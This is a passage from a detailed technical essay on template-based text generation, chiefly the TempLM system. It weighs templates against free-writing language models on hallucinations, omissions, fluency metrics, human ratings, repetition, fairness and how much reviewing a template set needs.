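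For comparison, Kasner and Dušek also ran an automatic check on the filled templates before any rewriting, and it found no missing or added facts on either dataset. After rewriting, it found 7 to 20 hallucinations per 100 texts on WebNLG, depending on the version of the system. For the full three-stage system, removing training examples that added or omitted facts cut hallucinations from about 15 to 7 per 100 texts but raised the share of omitted facts from about 5 to 15 per cent.

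Kasner and Dušek write that they cannot guarantee that the output is factually correct, and they advise using it with caution. The same limit applies to any later step that changes words, such as machine translation or a program that shortens texts to fit a screen.

### Reading the whole set or sampling the output

The alternative to a template set is to let the language model write freely, read a sample of its texts and estimate how often it goes wrong. Suppose a reviewer reads n texts and finds no error. If the true share of faulty texts is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p) to the power n. The convention for 95 per cent confidence is to rule out any error rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

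> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

With n = 300, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A system with exactly that error rate would produce 300 clean texts in a row about 4.9 per cent of the time. A system that errs once in 200 texts has a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that errs once in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. After a clean test, a website with 100,000 listings could still have about 1,000 false descriptions. To lower the bound to one error in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read 30,000 texts and find no errors.

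The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer overlooks three in ten, the bound for 300 clean texts rises from 1 to about 1.4 per cent.

More important, the bound only covers records like those in the sample. The formula is valid only if the 300 records are a random draw from those the system will process later. A sample of restaurants only from the training data's part of the world is no evidence about a new chain whose name the model has never processed. Results can differ even between two parts of one dataset. Zhang and colleagues built a large template set of the older kind from all the human descriptions in E2E, and it produced no detected errors on the test records but 4 on the validation records.

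TempLM's restaurant set had about 472 templates on average, each a sentence or two long, so reading them all once takes about as much work as reading 472 sampled texts. The review also covers records that don't exist yet, because the fixed words stay the same whatever the fields contain. The amount of reading doesn't grow when the required error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

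A reviewer who reads every template may still overlook a faulty one, and the system may then repeat the same false statement for thousands of records. Sampling the filled texts is a good way to catch an error that common. It also tests for problems that the templates don't show, such as wrong data and values that don't fit. Sampling is therefore still useful after someone has read the whole set, although a clean sample is no longer the only evidence that the output is correct.

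### TempLM on familiar and unfamiliar names

Zhang and colleagues compared TempLM with the BART model it is based on, using the standard E2E test records. A program searched each text for phrases that matched a value other than the one in the record, such as "five star" for a restaurant rated 3 out of 5. With 1,090 training examples, BART made an average of 6.0 such errors over three training runs, and TempLM made none. BART's errors were already rare, since these counts cover the entire test set.

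With all 42,000 training examples, BART made no errors on the test set either. On the validation set it made one error in three runs, an average of 0.3. So when the records were familiar and the model had plenty of training data, the templates were not measurably more faithful than free writing.

The program only recognises phrases on a fixed list, so it would not count an unlisted embellishment such as "delicious". It would probably also miss the error in the sentence that calls the Crown Plaza Hotel a Chinese restaurant, because the hotel, the cuisine and the area all occur in the record. BART's perfect score with full training data is therefore good evidence that it rarely changed a price or a rating, but weaker evidence that it never mixed up names.

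TempLM's zero detected errors also need qualifying, because no person had sanitised the templates and about 5.2 per cent of them, or roughly 25 out of 472, still contained a lexicalised value. When Zhang and colleagues left out the refinement step, the share rose to 12.1 per cent and the outputs still had no detected errors. Errors appeared only when they left out automatic validation, which raised the share to 21.4 per cent and produced 2.7 errors on average. The selector evidently avoided using most of the faulty templates for records they didn't suit. The experiment therefore tested the automatic system rather than the guarantee, which requires a clean set of templates. Checking only the outputs would have revealed none of the roughly 25 templates that a reader could have identified as false if used for the wrong restaurant.

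For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues made up 54 records with names that were not in the training data. They used three areas (Times Square, Central Park and Union Station), three cuisines (Thai, Russian and German) and four chains (McDonald's, Subway, Starbucks and KFC). The chains served as both restaurants and nearby landmarks. This time people checked the outputs by hand.

| System | Unfaithful texts out of 54 records |
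|---|---|
| BART | 83.3% |
| KGPT, a model with extra pretraining on structured facts | 16.6% |
| Neighbor Splicing, which assembles text from training examples | 100% |
| TempLM | 0% |

BART repeatedly misused or replaced the name of the area. Given a McDonald's in Central Park that serves Thai food, it wrote "Central park is a restaurant that serves thai food. it is located near subway." For a McDonald's in Times Square, it named the restaurant "the Times Square", and several times it replaced the area with "the city center", a phrase common in the training data. A template cannot produce these errors because each field has a fixed position in the sentence.

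The contrast is real, but the 83 per cent error rate doesn't apply to free writing in general. The BART model in this test was trained on only 1,090 examples, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a result on it for the version trained on 42,000. KGPT made a fifth as many errors on the same records, so much of the figure is specific to one small model. Neighbor Splicing also failed on ordinary records after training on the reduced data, making 543 errors on the test set, so its result is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar names.

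The test of TempLM was also narrower than it looks. The printed records all fill the same five fields, and TempLM groups restaurants by their combination of fields. If the other records follow the same pattern, all 54 went to a single cluster with at most five templates. Even 54 independent draws with no errors would only bound the error rate at about 5.6 per cent, and these records were combinations of ten names. Anyone who read the cluster's templates and found no stray values in them would have known the result before the test.

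### Error rates of newer models

A BART model from 2022 is a weak baseline. For current models, the published rates depend on the length of the records, how unusual they are, and who judges the texts.

Large models now make few mistakes when describing short lists of facts. Lango and Dušek had Llama 3.3 describe the WebNLG test records, and an automatic judge found unsupported facts in 4.4 per cent of the texts. The rate was 2.7 per cent on another set with real facts and 1.8 per cent on one with invented names, but 20.9 per cent on one with swapped names.

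That last figure is hard to interpret because the judge was the same Llama model. The judge also flagged more additions from a rule-based program on the swapped records (6.9 per cent) than on the true ones (3.4 per cent), even though such a program has no memorised facts to interfere. Judging errors therefore probably explain part of Llama's increase. The rest may reflect a real tendency to fall back on familiar facts, like the date of the battle.

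Kochelka and colleagues looked for the same effect in newer models and found that it was small. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Two language models judged every text. The table shows the share of texts with hallucinated information. Each range covers the records that the writing model classed as true, altered or invented.

| Models that wrote the texts | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Pro |
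|---|---|---|
| Large, over 100 billion parameters | 0.6–0.7% | 3.2–10.7% |
| Medium | 1.3–2.4% | 6.9–15.2% |
| Small | 3.6–12.8% | 13.0–15.9% |

Both judges rated the same texts, but their figures for the large models differ by a factor of between 5 and 15. Kimi's overall scores agreed better with human scores, particularly on 108 texts that Kochelka and colleagues had not used to tune the judges' instructions. Kimi's column is therefore the better guide, but the researchers warn against treating either judge's error labels as exact. The figures for the small models also include many texts in Upper Sorbian, which those models can hardly write.

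Kimi judged that each of three other errors (reversed relations, wrong relations and wrong entities) occurred in 0.4 to 1.3 per cent of the large models' texts. A sample can easily miss errors this rare. A model that hallucinates in 0.6 per cent of its texts has about a one in six chance of producing no hallucinations in a 300-text test.

Models make more errors on longer records. Song and colleagues tested models on 100 records from each of five subject areas and had GPT-5.1 count the errors, including misleading and badly written passages. GPT-4.1, a closed model from 2025, made 0.12 errors per text on short lists of facts about people and things. It made 0.76 per text on weather forecasts, which required summarising thousands of tokens of measurements, and 1.05 on mobile phone specifications. Extra training helped in some subject areas. After training on some 40,000 pairs of facts and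 human descriptions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters made only two errors in 100 ice hockey reports, but it still made 1.86 per weather forecast.

Restaurant listings resemble the short lists of facts, so a good current model would probably describe most of them correctly, including a McDonald's in Central Park. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of 2026 as writers. Kochelka and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only to check how well judges agree with people, and stronger models may well do better than those in the table. Since 2022, the case for templates on accuracy alone has weakened for websites that can accept one false sentence in every few hundred, but it remains strong where a single false sentence would do serious harm.

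### Omissions and the selector's choices

A template set can pass every check so far and still produce texts that leave out what a customer most needs. For example, the template "[name] is a restaurant" is faithful for every restaurant in the data but includes only the name.

Zhang and colleagues used the same list of phrases to count omissions. They recorded an error when the record had a value for a field but the program found no phrase for that field in the text.

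| Training examples | Records | Omissions, BART | Omissions, TempLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,090 | Validation | 182.0 | 308.7 |
| 42,000 | Validation | 256.3 | 365.7 |
| 42,000 | Test | 110.7 | 506.7 |

(For the small training set, the paper also prints 471.7 ± 62.9 omissions by TempLM on the test records. The same two numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as the count of templates, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.)

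TempLM omitted more facts than BART in every row, from 1.4 to 4.6 times as many. More training data did not reduce its omissions. The program overstates omissions because it counts a fact as missing whenever the wording is not on the list. That should affect BART at least as much as TempLM, since free text contains more unusual wordings, so the gap is unlikely to come from the counting alone.

The scoring method may explain this. Each added word lowers a text's probability, so a template that omits a fact can score higher than one that includes it, unless the model assigns a high probability to the fact appearing.

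How much an omission matters depends on the text's purpose. The crowd workers who wrote the E2E descriptions were free to skip details, so Zhang and colleagues concentrate on false statements. A missing landmark does little harm, but a missing allergy in a summary of a patient's record could be worse than a false statement that a doctor would notice at once.

Reading a template shows which fields it lacks. For the restaurant data, a program can check this, because all the records in a cluster fill the same fields. If every template in the cluster contains [rating], every text for those records will include the rating. If only some contain it, whether a text includes the rating depends on which template the selector chooses, and reading the templates can't show how often it will choose one without it.

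Suppose a cluster has two templates, "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the [area]" and "[name] is a [food] restaurant with a [rating] customer rating", and a reviewer approves both. The selector might use the template with the rating for highly rated restaurants and the other for poorly rated ones, perhaps because the training descriptions tended to omit bad ratings out of politeness. Every text would be faithful, yet customers would only read about good ratings. Finding this pattern requires running the selector on many records and counting which template it picks for which values. This is sampling again, and the result still depends on which records are in the sample. The alternative is to replace the selector's choice with a rule, for instance that a text must include the rating whenever the record has one.

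## What is lost in fluency and how it is measured

The template "[name] serves [food] food" never gives a restaurant the wrong cuisine, but it produces "Aromi serves fast food food" when a record lists fast food. This repetition is a loss of fluency, a term people also use for at least three other problems, each with its own cause.

| Problem | Text from a template | What a person might write |
|---|---|---|
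| A value does not fit the words around it | "Aromi serves fast food food." | "Aromi serves fast food." |
| The sentences join stiffly | "Aromi is a restaurant. Aromi serves Chinese food. Aromi is in the city centre." | "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre." |
| Many texts repeat the same wording | Thirty listings in a row that all begin "[name] is a [food] restaurant in the" | Thirty listings with a mixture of openings |
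| The template suits most records but not this one | "Helmuth von Schneider was born in Düren and died in Düren." | "Helmuth von Schneider was born and died in Düren." |

A reviewer can find the doubled "food" by trying the possible values, and can see a stiff series of sentences in the template itself. Repetition across texts is harder to notice, because each text may be good on its own and only someone who reads many of them will mind. The sentence about Düren reads well for anyone who died away from their birthplace, so to spot the problem a reviewer has to think of people who died where they were born.

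### Counting shared words

Most published fluency scores come from programs that compare a system's text with references, which are texts that people wrote for the same record. The best-known score is BLEU. The program takes every single word in the system's text, and every sequence of two, three and four words, and checks how many of each also occur in a reference. This gives four proportions, p₁ to p₄, which it combines as follows:

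> BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b penalises short texts. It is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the text. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. (Dušek and colleagues describe BLEU as a harmonic mean, but the standard formula uses the geometric mean, as here.)

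Suppose the only reference is "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre", and three systems describe the same record. The counts below ignore punctuation.

| Text | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aromi is an Chinese restaurant in the city centre" | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 66.1 |
| "Aromi is a French restaurant in the city centre" | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 59.7 |
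| "Aromi, a restaurant in the city centre, serves Chinese food" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 44.2 |

The ungrammatical sentence scores highest, followed by the false one. The only sentence that is both true and grammatical scores lowest because it reorders the facts, which breaks up more of the reference's word sequences than a single wrong word does.

The example is harsher than a real evaluation, in which researchers add up the counts over a whole test set and a sequence may match any of several references. The E2E test set has 4,693 references for 630 records, or about seven each. If one worker had written "serves Chinese food", the third sentence would get credit for that phrase. Scores on such a set are therefore less erratic than in the table, but they still measure how closely a text resembles what a few workers happened to write.

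ROUGE-L, another common score, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the sentence with the low BLEU score, that series is "Aromi a restaurant in the city centre". Its seven words are 7/10 of the sentence and 7/9 of the reference, and the harmonic mean of these fractions gives a score of 73.7. Both faulty sentences score 88.9.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and a program pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Serves Chinese food" can get partial credit for resembling "Chinese restaurant". But "French" and "Chinese" appear in similar contexts, so naming the wrong cuisine may lower the score very little.

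Fluency can also be scored without references. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to grade the fluency of texts from 0 to 4, regardless of whether the content is true. Understandable text with minor grammatical mistakes gets a 2, and text that reads like good human writing gets a 4. "Aromi is an Chinese restaurant" would presumably get a 2, and the sentence with the lowest BLEU score a 3 or 4. These grades are much closer to what fluency means than BLEU scores are. But the model grades one text at a time, so thirty listings with identical wording could each get a 4.

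### TempLM's scores beside BART's

Zhang and colleagues measured fluency only by comparison with references. The differences below are BART's score minus TempLM's.

| Dataset and training examples | Records | BLEU, BART | BLEU, TempLM | Difference in BLEU | Difference in ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio, 2,896 | Test | 40.8 | 40.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| E2E, 1,090 | Test | 66.2 | 61.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
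| E2E, 1,090 | Validation | 70.8 | 64.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| E2E, 42,000 | Test | 67.1 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| E2E, 42,000 | Validation | 69.8 | 65.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

On the test records, templates lower BLEU by between half a point and almost ten points. The gap is largest with the larger training set, and most of the increase comes from a drop in TempLM's score. With almost forty times as many examples, BART, which generates text without templates, gained only 0.9 points, while TempLM, which is limited to about 500 templates, lost 4.1. On the validation records, TempLM improved slightly with more data, and the gap narrowed.

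Omissions probably explain much of the 9.7-point gap in BLEU. With the full training data, TempLM left out roughly 0.6 more facts per text than BART on the test records, but only about 0.2 more on the validation records. Leaving out facts shortens a text, and BLEU penalizes texts that are shorter than the references. If a system's texts are a tenth shorter, a score of 66 drops to 59. ROUGE-L has no separate length penalty, and the ROUGE-L gap on the test records was about the same with either amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues don't report text lengths, so this explanation can't be confirmed from their figures. If it is right, the worst result for templates comes mainly from missing facts rather than clumsy prose.

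The gap on SynthBio is small for other reasons. There are so many ways to write a 93-word biography that even BART matches the references only moderately well, which leaves less room for the two systems to differ. The references also began as drafts by a language model, so their phrasing is probably conventional and easier for a template to reproduce. Refinement, which repairs faulty phrases, also helped, since TempLM scored 35.2 without it.

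The SynthBio average also hides a difference between occupations. Zhang and colleagues report separate scores for two of the eight clusters:

| Cluster | BLEU, BART | BLEU, TempLM | BERTScore, BART | BERTScore, TempLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 44.0 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Spies | 40.5 | 34.4 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| All eight occupations | 40.8 | 40.3 | 55.2 | 54.3 |

The templates do not lower these scores for writers, but they lower BLEU by about six points for spies. The size of this drop is uncertain because TempLM's BLEU score for spies varied a good deal between training runs (standard error 2.4). The drop may occur because the spies' records differ more from one another, so ten templates suit fewer of them.

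No readers rated the fluency of these texts. When Zhang and colleagues call TempLM more fluent than earlier template systems, they mean that its output is closer to the references, and whether it is closer depends on the score. With the small training set, TempLM has a higher BLEU than the hidden-state system of Wiseman and colleagues (61.5 against 55.2) but a lower ROUGE-L (64.5 against 65.7).

The same problem affects their comparison with templates written by volunteers. For writers' biographies, the average volunteer's templates had a BERTScore of 51.3, compared with 58.8 for TempLM's. But TempLM's templates come from a model that was trained to imitate biographies from the same collection as the references. A volunteer who wrote a better sentence in different words would have scored lower. BLEU also changes with the number of templates. It rose to 64.0 on the small restaurant set when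 the researchers skipped automatic validation and kept about 2,000 templates.

### What readers made of templates

Readers rated template systems in the E2E Challenge of 2017 and 2018. For *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) had crowd workers compare five systems' descriptions of the same restaurant. To judge naturalness, workers saw only the texts and answered the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" To judge quality, they also saw the restaurant's record and considered grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that seemed important.

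The rankings covered 21 systems. A range such as 2–4 means the system ranked in that range in at least 95 per cent of repeated calculations. The last column is from the longer report by Dušek and colleagues, who counted the different three-word sequences in each system's output after replacing restaurant names with a placeholder.

| System | Method | BLEU | Rank for naturalness | Rank for quality | Different three-word sequences |
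|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural, with a check for missing facts | 66.2 | 2–3 | 1 | 507 |
| TGen | Neural, with a check for missing facts | 65.9 | 4–8 | 3–6 | 597 |
| TUDA | Handwritten templates | 56.6 | 5–10 | 2–4 | 143 |
| Sheff2 | Neural, without a check | 54.4 | 1 | 20–21 | 262 |
| FORGe3 | Templates taken from human texts | 46.0 | 20–21 | 15–16 | 896 |
| TR2 | Templates taken from human texts | 42.0 | 20–21 | 15–16 | 4,687 |
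| Crowd workers | One human text per record | – | – | – | 5,166 |

TUDA's handwritten templates scored 9.4 BLEU points below TGen, a gap nearly equal to TempLM's largest deficit against BART. But the workers' judgments showed no clear difference between TUDA and TGen on either question. A BLEU gap of that size therefore doesn't prove that readers will find the templates worse.

TUDA may have scored low for a different reason than TempLM. Its texts were the longest of any system's, averaging 31 words, compared with 24 for the crowd workers' texts. Its templates mention every fact in the record, whereas the workers sometimes skipped one. BLEU scores fall when a text includes facts that no reference mentions, as well as when it says less than the references.

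The templates that programs had extracted from human descriptions did far worse and came last for naturalness. So the source of a template seems to matter more than the fact that it is a template. Like FORGe3 and TR2, TempLM extracts its templates automatically, but it takes them from a model's output, which is more regular than human prose. Its BLEU score is consistent with either result, so it is unknown where readers would rank it.

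Sheff2's results show why naturalness and quality have to be assessed separately. Its texts averaged only 17 words, and it came first for naturalness but tied for last in quality. A short sentence that leaves out half the record can sound entirely natural to a reader who hasn't seen the record, so a template set with many omissions could also do well on a naturalness test.

Templates also did well in the 2017 WebNLG Challenge, which used encyclopaedic facts. *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021) notes that human judges preferred a system that combined templates with grammar rules to the eight other entries. It cites the usual explanation, that template systems make fewer grammatical errors, don't drop or invent content, and don't get stuck repeating themselves within a text.

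The competing neural networks were weak by later standards, so these rankings are weak evidence of how templates compare with a large language model. More recent ratings cover rule-based programs instead of template lists. In a blind test by Warczyński and colleagues, experts found clumsy or ungrammatical language in 13 per cent of the texts from a model-written program, 16 per cent of BART's and 19 per cent of Llama 3's, although BART had by far the highest BLEU score. With 75 texts per system, the difference between the program and Llama 3 is four or five texts. In a later test by Lango and Dušek, the figure for their program was 19 per cent, close to those for BART and Llama 3.3. Fixed rules can therefore produce sentences no clumsier than a large model's, at least for short lists of facts. Neither test included the strongest models of 2026, which may well write better than Llama 3.3.

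### Repetition across many texts

The challenge's workers compared five descriptions of one restaurant, each from a different system, so they could not notice that TUDA describes every restaurant in much the same way. Apart from restaurant names, its texts for the whole test set used 57 different words, compared with 542 in the same number of human texts, and every three-word sequence in TUDA's texts occurred more than once.

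Freely generated text is repetitive too. Slug won the competition with about a tenth as many different three-word sequences as the crowd workers. TR2 came close to the human figure, but readers put it at the bottom for naturalness, so variety alone doesn't make a text read well. The variety lost by using templates should be measured against the output of the model they replace, since readers would otherwise get that output. TUDA's loss is still large by this measure, but the factor is about four, compared with thirty-six when measured against the crowd workers.

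TempLM keeps at most five templates for each combination of fields, so among any six restaurants with the same fields, at least two must share a template. Repetition is more frequent when the selector uses some templates more than others. The probability that two randomly chosen listings with the same fields share a template is the sum of the squares of each template's share of the listings. If the selector uses five templates equally, this is 5 × 0.2², or 20 per cent. If it uses one template for 60 per cent of listings and each of the others for 10 per cent, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 40 per cent. An operator can calculate this from a log of the selector's choices, without references or raters.

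*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, April 2026) suggests that readers don't necessarily mind a formula. The researchers collected replies to Reddit posts by people seeking support. They divided the replies into ten "tactics", such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the post, giving advice, and sharing a similar experience, then searched for recurring sequences of tactics.

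The typical model reply may open with sympathy. It then paraphrases and validates, in either order and any number of times, and perhaps adds some encouragement. After that, it alternates advice and information with reassurance. The researchers described this structure as five nested patterns, each longer than the last, and counted how many replies fit.

| Writers | Posts | Replies that fit the patterns |
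|---|---|---|
| People with a background in psychology | 101 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 101 | 83–90% |
| Reddit users | 1,000 | 6% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 1,000 | 60–83% |

The larger set is the fairer test because the researchers found the patterns in the smaller one. When a model's reply fitted the patterns, they covered 81 to 92 per cent of its tactics. The figure for Reddit users is low partly because some 68 per cent of their comments shared a personal experience, a tactic the patterns don't include.

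On the smaller set, 500 participants rated how empathic the replies were on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The participants evidently liked the formulaic replies, but the study doesn't show that the formula was the reason, because the models' replies differed from the human ones in much more than the order of their tactics. A better test would compare replies from one model that follow the pattern with replies from the same model that don't.

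These patterns are very different from TempLM's templates because they fix what each part of a reply does and leave the words open. The researchers class both "I'm so sorry to hear that" and "Wow, what a beautiful story" as expressions of emotion. A paraphrase is different for every post because it restates what that person wrote. Similarly, thousands of different sentences could describe a restaurant by giving the name, then the food, then the location. Somebody who had read the pattern for empathic replies would know that advice was coming but not whether it was good. The patterns therefore describe a model's habits without making its wording reviewable.

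They do weaken one objection to templates, because a model writing freely may also be formulaic. But readers are more likely to notice repeated words than a repeated order of tactics, and even the order may become tiresome. Each participant read only four to eight replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after several conversations, though they didn't test this. They also worry that using the same formula in every situation ignores some of what makes each one different, and that people may start to expect the formula from one another.

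The harm from repetition depends mostly on how many of the texts one person reads. A visitor who looks up a single restaurant can't notice that the next listing has the same wording. Somebody who scrolls through thirty listings will notice, but may be glad to find the price in the same place each time. A companion chatbot that talked to the same person every day using a fixed set of sentences would probably become unbearable within a week.

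### When the loss falls on some people more than others

Zhang and colleagues write that they deliberately gave up linguistic diversity to make the output more faithful, and that this loss may affect some groups more than others in real use. They call this a fairness question and leave it for later work. They don't name any groups or measure the effect, but their method suggests how it could happen.

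Automatic validation keeps the templates with the best average score across a cluster. Suppose nine in ten people in a set of biographies grew up with a mother and a father, and one in ten grew up with a grandmother. A template that begins "Born to [mother] and [father]" will score better on average than one that can also mention a grandmother. The biographies of people raised by a grandmother will then omit their upbringing or describe it awkwardly, while the others read well. The scores for spies and writers show that the loss of fluency can vary between groups of records, although the warning is mainly about groups other than occupations.

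People who sort texts by hand can have the same problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues thought tactics such as saying "Praying for you" or calling someone "honey" might be typical of certain groups, but left them out of the final list because they were too rare.

An average score can easily miss this kind of loss. If scores fell by 20 points on one record in twenty, the average would fall by about one point, less than any of the gaps between TempLM and BART on the restaurant data. Anyone testing a template set for this loss has to score each group separately and should also ask readers from those groups, since the references may contain few texts about people like them.

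## How many templates, and what the number does to review

The size of a TempLM template set depends on the number of clusters and on how many templates the program keeps in each. This gives 80 templates for the biographies and at most 545 for the restaurants. Some of the restaurant templates are duplicates, and after removing them, Zhang and colleagues had an average of 471.7 over three training runs.

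Most of the duplicates seem to come from refinement, the step that rewrites words unsuited to other records. Without refinement, the average was 534.3. Two templates that differ only in a stray value, such as "a so-so rating" and "a poor rating", become identical once refinement replaces both values with [rating].

Templates made from human descriptions are rarely duplicates. Zhang and colleagues delexicalised all of the roughly 42,000 descriptions in the restaurant training data and got 39,964 different templates, about 95 per cent of the possible number. BART's descriptions of 5,450 records produced about 2,047, or 38 per cent. Repeats should be more common in the larger collection, so the real difference is probably even greater. The list of templates is short enough to read largely because many of the model's descriptions produce the same templates.

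### Why grouping by fields works only for short records

An optional field is either present or absent, so n optional fields allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Dušek and colleagues excluded records without a name from their pilot study, because a recommendation needs a name. If the full restaurant data follows the same rule, seven of the eight fields are optional, which allows 128 combinations. Novikova and colleagues gave every record at least three fields, which rules out eight combinations and leaves 120. Of these, 109 occur in the training data.

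Each additional field doubles the list:

| Optional fields | Possible combinations | Templates, at five for each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 163,840 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,242,880 |

If all but one of SynthBio's 78 fields were optional, there would be about 1.5 × 10²³ possible combinations of fields. Real records use fewer because some fields tend to appear together. For example, a person with a date of death usually has a place of death too. SynthBio also has only 2,249 records, so it contains at most 2,249 combinations.

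But if nearly everyone has a different combination, most clusters contain one person, and automatic validation has no other records to test a template on. A template with a stray "South Korea" in it would pass, because the only record to test it on would be the South Korean's. A new person with a combination not in the training data would have no templates.

Grouping by occupation gives each cluster about 200 people, enough to test a template on, but their records don't all contain the same facts. Suppose every template needs six optional facts, and the records contain each fact for 80 per cent of people, independently of the others. A given template then fits 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the people in the cluster. About 5 per cent of people have no template that fits if the ten templates all need different facts, and 74 per cent have none if the templates all need the same six. These numbers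 are invented, but templates that score well on the same records probably share many fields.

Templates that need fewer facts fit more people but leave more out. The coarse grouping also makes omissions harder to check than in the restaurant data. Some spies' records have a cause of death and others don't, so the templates can't all mention it.

An intermediate grouping, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, could split each occupation by a few facts that change a biography's outline, such as whether the person has died, married or had children. Those three yes-or-no distinctions would turn eight clusters into 64 and 80 templates into 640. If each template were as long as the average biography, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 words, and each cluster would have only about 25 people to test templates on.

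### What filtering and repair do to the set

To measure what each step contributes, Zhang and colleagues first removed refinement and then removed automatic validation as well.

| Version of TempLM | Restaurant templates | Share with a lexicalised value | BLEU, restaurants | Biography templates | BLEU, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 471.7 | 5.2% | 61.5 | 80 | 40.3 |
| Without refinement | 534.3 | 12.1% | 61.4 | 80 | 35.2 |
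| Without refinement or automatic validation | 2,047.3 | 21.4% | 64.0 | 1,511 | 36.4 |

Validation and refinement help a reviewer more than the percentages alone show, because they reduce the number of templates as well as the share that are faulty. Multiplying the two gives about 438 faulty restaurant templates without either step, 65 after validation and 25 after refinement.

On the restaurant data, validation lowers BLEU by 2.6 points. It removes about 1,500 templates. Roughly 1,140 of those had no detected lexicalised value, and the program dropped them because they were less probable on average than the five it kept. An extra template can never lower the probability of the best available text, since the selector can still pick the text it would have picked without it. BLEU doesn't have to rise with that probability, but here it was higher with the extra templates. The size of the gain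 is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about one point.

The larger set may also be less repetitive, because it has about 19 templates per cluster instead of five. If the selector used them all equally, the chance that two listings with the same fields share a template would fall from 20 to about 5 per cent.

For biographies, the full method has about a nineteenth as many templates as the unfiltered set and scores 3.9 points higher. Validation alone lowered the score from 36.4 to 35.2, and the whole improvement came from refinement, so these results don't show that a smaller set is better in itself. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version that refines all 1,511 templates, which might have scored higher still.

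Repair probably matters so much more here because the templates are longer. If every word in a template had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong for other records, a 20-word restaurant template would have an 18 per cent chance of containing a bad word, and a 93-word biography template a 61 per cent chance. Ranking the candidates helps when most of them are sound, but even the ten best may need rewriting when most contain a bad word.

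Zhang and colleagues tested each dataset only with the chosen budget and with no budget. Ten templates per restaurant cluster might recover most of the lost 2.6 points, and three might do almost as well as five. Anyone setting a budget for a real system would have to try several values.

### Forty thousand templates against five hundred

The 39,964 templates from human descriptions are the largest set in the study. Zhang and colleagues chose among them with the same kind of BART selector as in TempLM. They compared the result with a TempLM set of 509 templates, also built with the full training data.

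| Measure | Records | 39,964 templates from human descriptions | 509 templates from TempLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Test | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| BLEU | Validation | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| ROUGE-L | Test | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| ROUGE-L | Validation | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Omissions | Test | 516.0 | 506.7 |
| Omissions | Validation | 425.7 | 365.7 |

The large set has almost 80 times as many templates as the small one. The extra templates may add variety, but they don't bring the text consistently closer to the human descriptions. The large set does slightly better on the test records and slightly worse on the validation records. It also leaves out at least as many facts.

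Templates from human descriptions do work better when there are more of them, though. The small training set yielded about 978 templates, which scored 52.1 on the test records with 46.7 detected errors. With 39,964 templates, the score was six points higher and there were no detected errors. The large set has about 367 templates per cluster, so BART can nearly always find one that suits the record.

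Zhang and colleagues also ran the human templates with a simple rule in place of BART. With the rule, the larger set did worse than the smaller one, as BLEU fell from 45.3 to 36.8 and detected errors rose from 110.7 to 183.7. The templates from the full training data were therefore far from safe on their own, and the clean test result depended on BART, which nobody can inspect.

Choosing from so many templates is also slow. Zhang and colleagues report that BART took hours to choose templates for the test and validation records. They call the large set impractical for that reason and because people can't realistically inspect it.

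Pooling templates from several people had a smaller effect. Ten volunteers, five for each of two occupations, wrote an average of eleven biography templates each. Zhang and colleagues ran each volunteer's templates separately, then combined the five sets for each occupation into a pool of about 55.

| Biographies | One volunteer, BERTScore | Five volunteers together | TempLM, ten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
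| Writers | 51.3 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Spies | 42.2 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The larger pool helped more with spies, probably because their records are more varied and give additional templates more cases to cover. Ten templates from TempLM still scored higher than 55 written by people. Because the score favours TempLM's wording, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of pooling than about whether TempLM or people write better templates.

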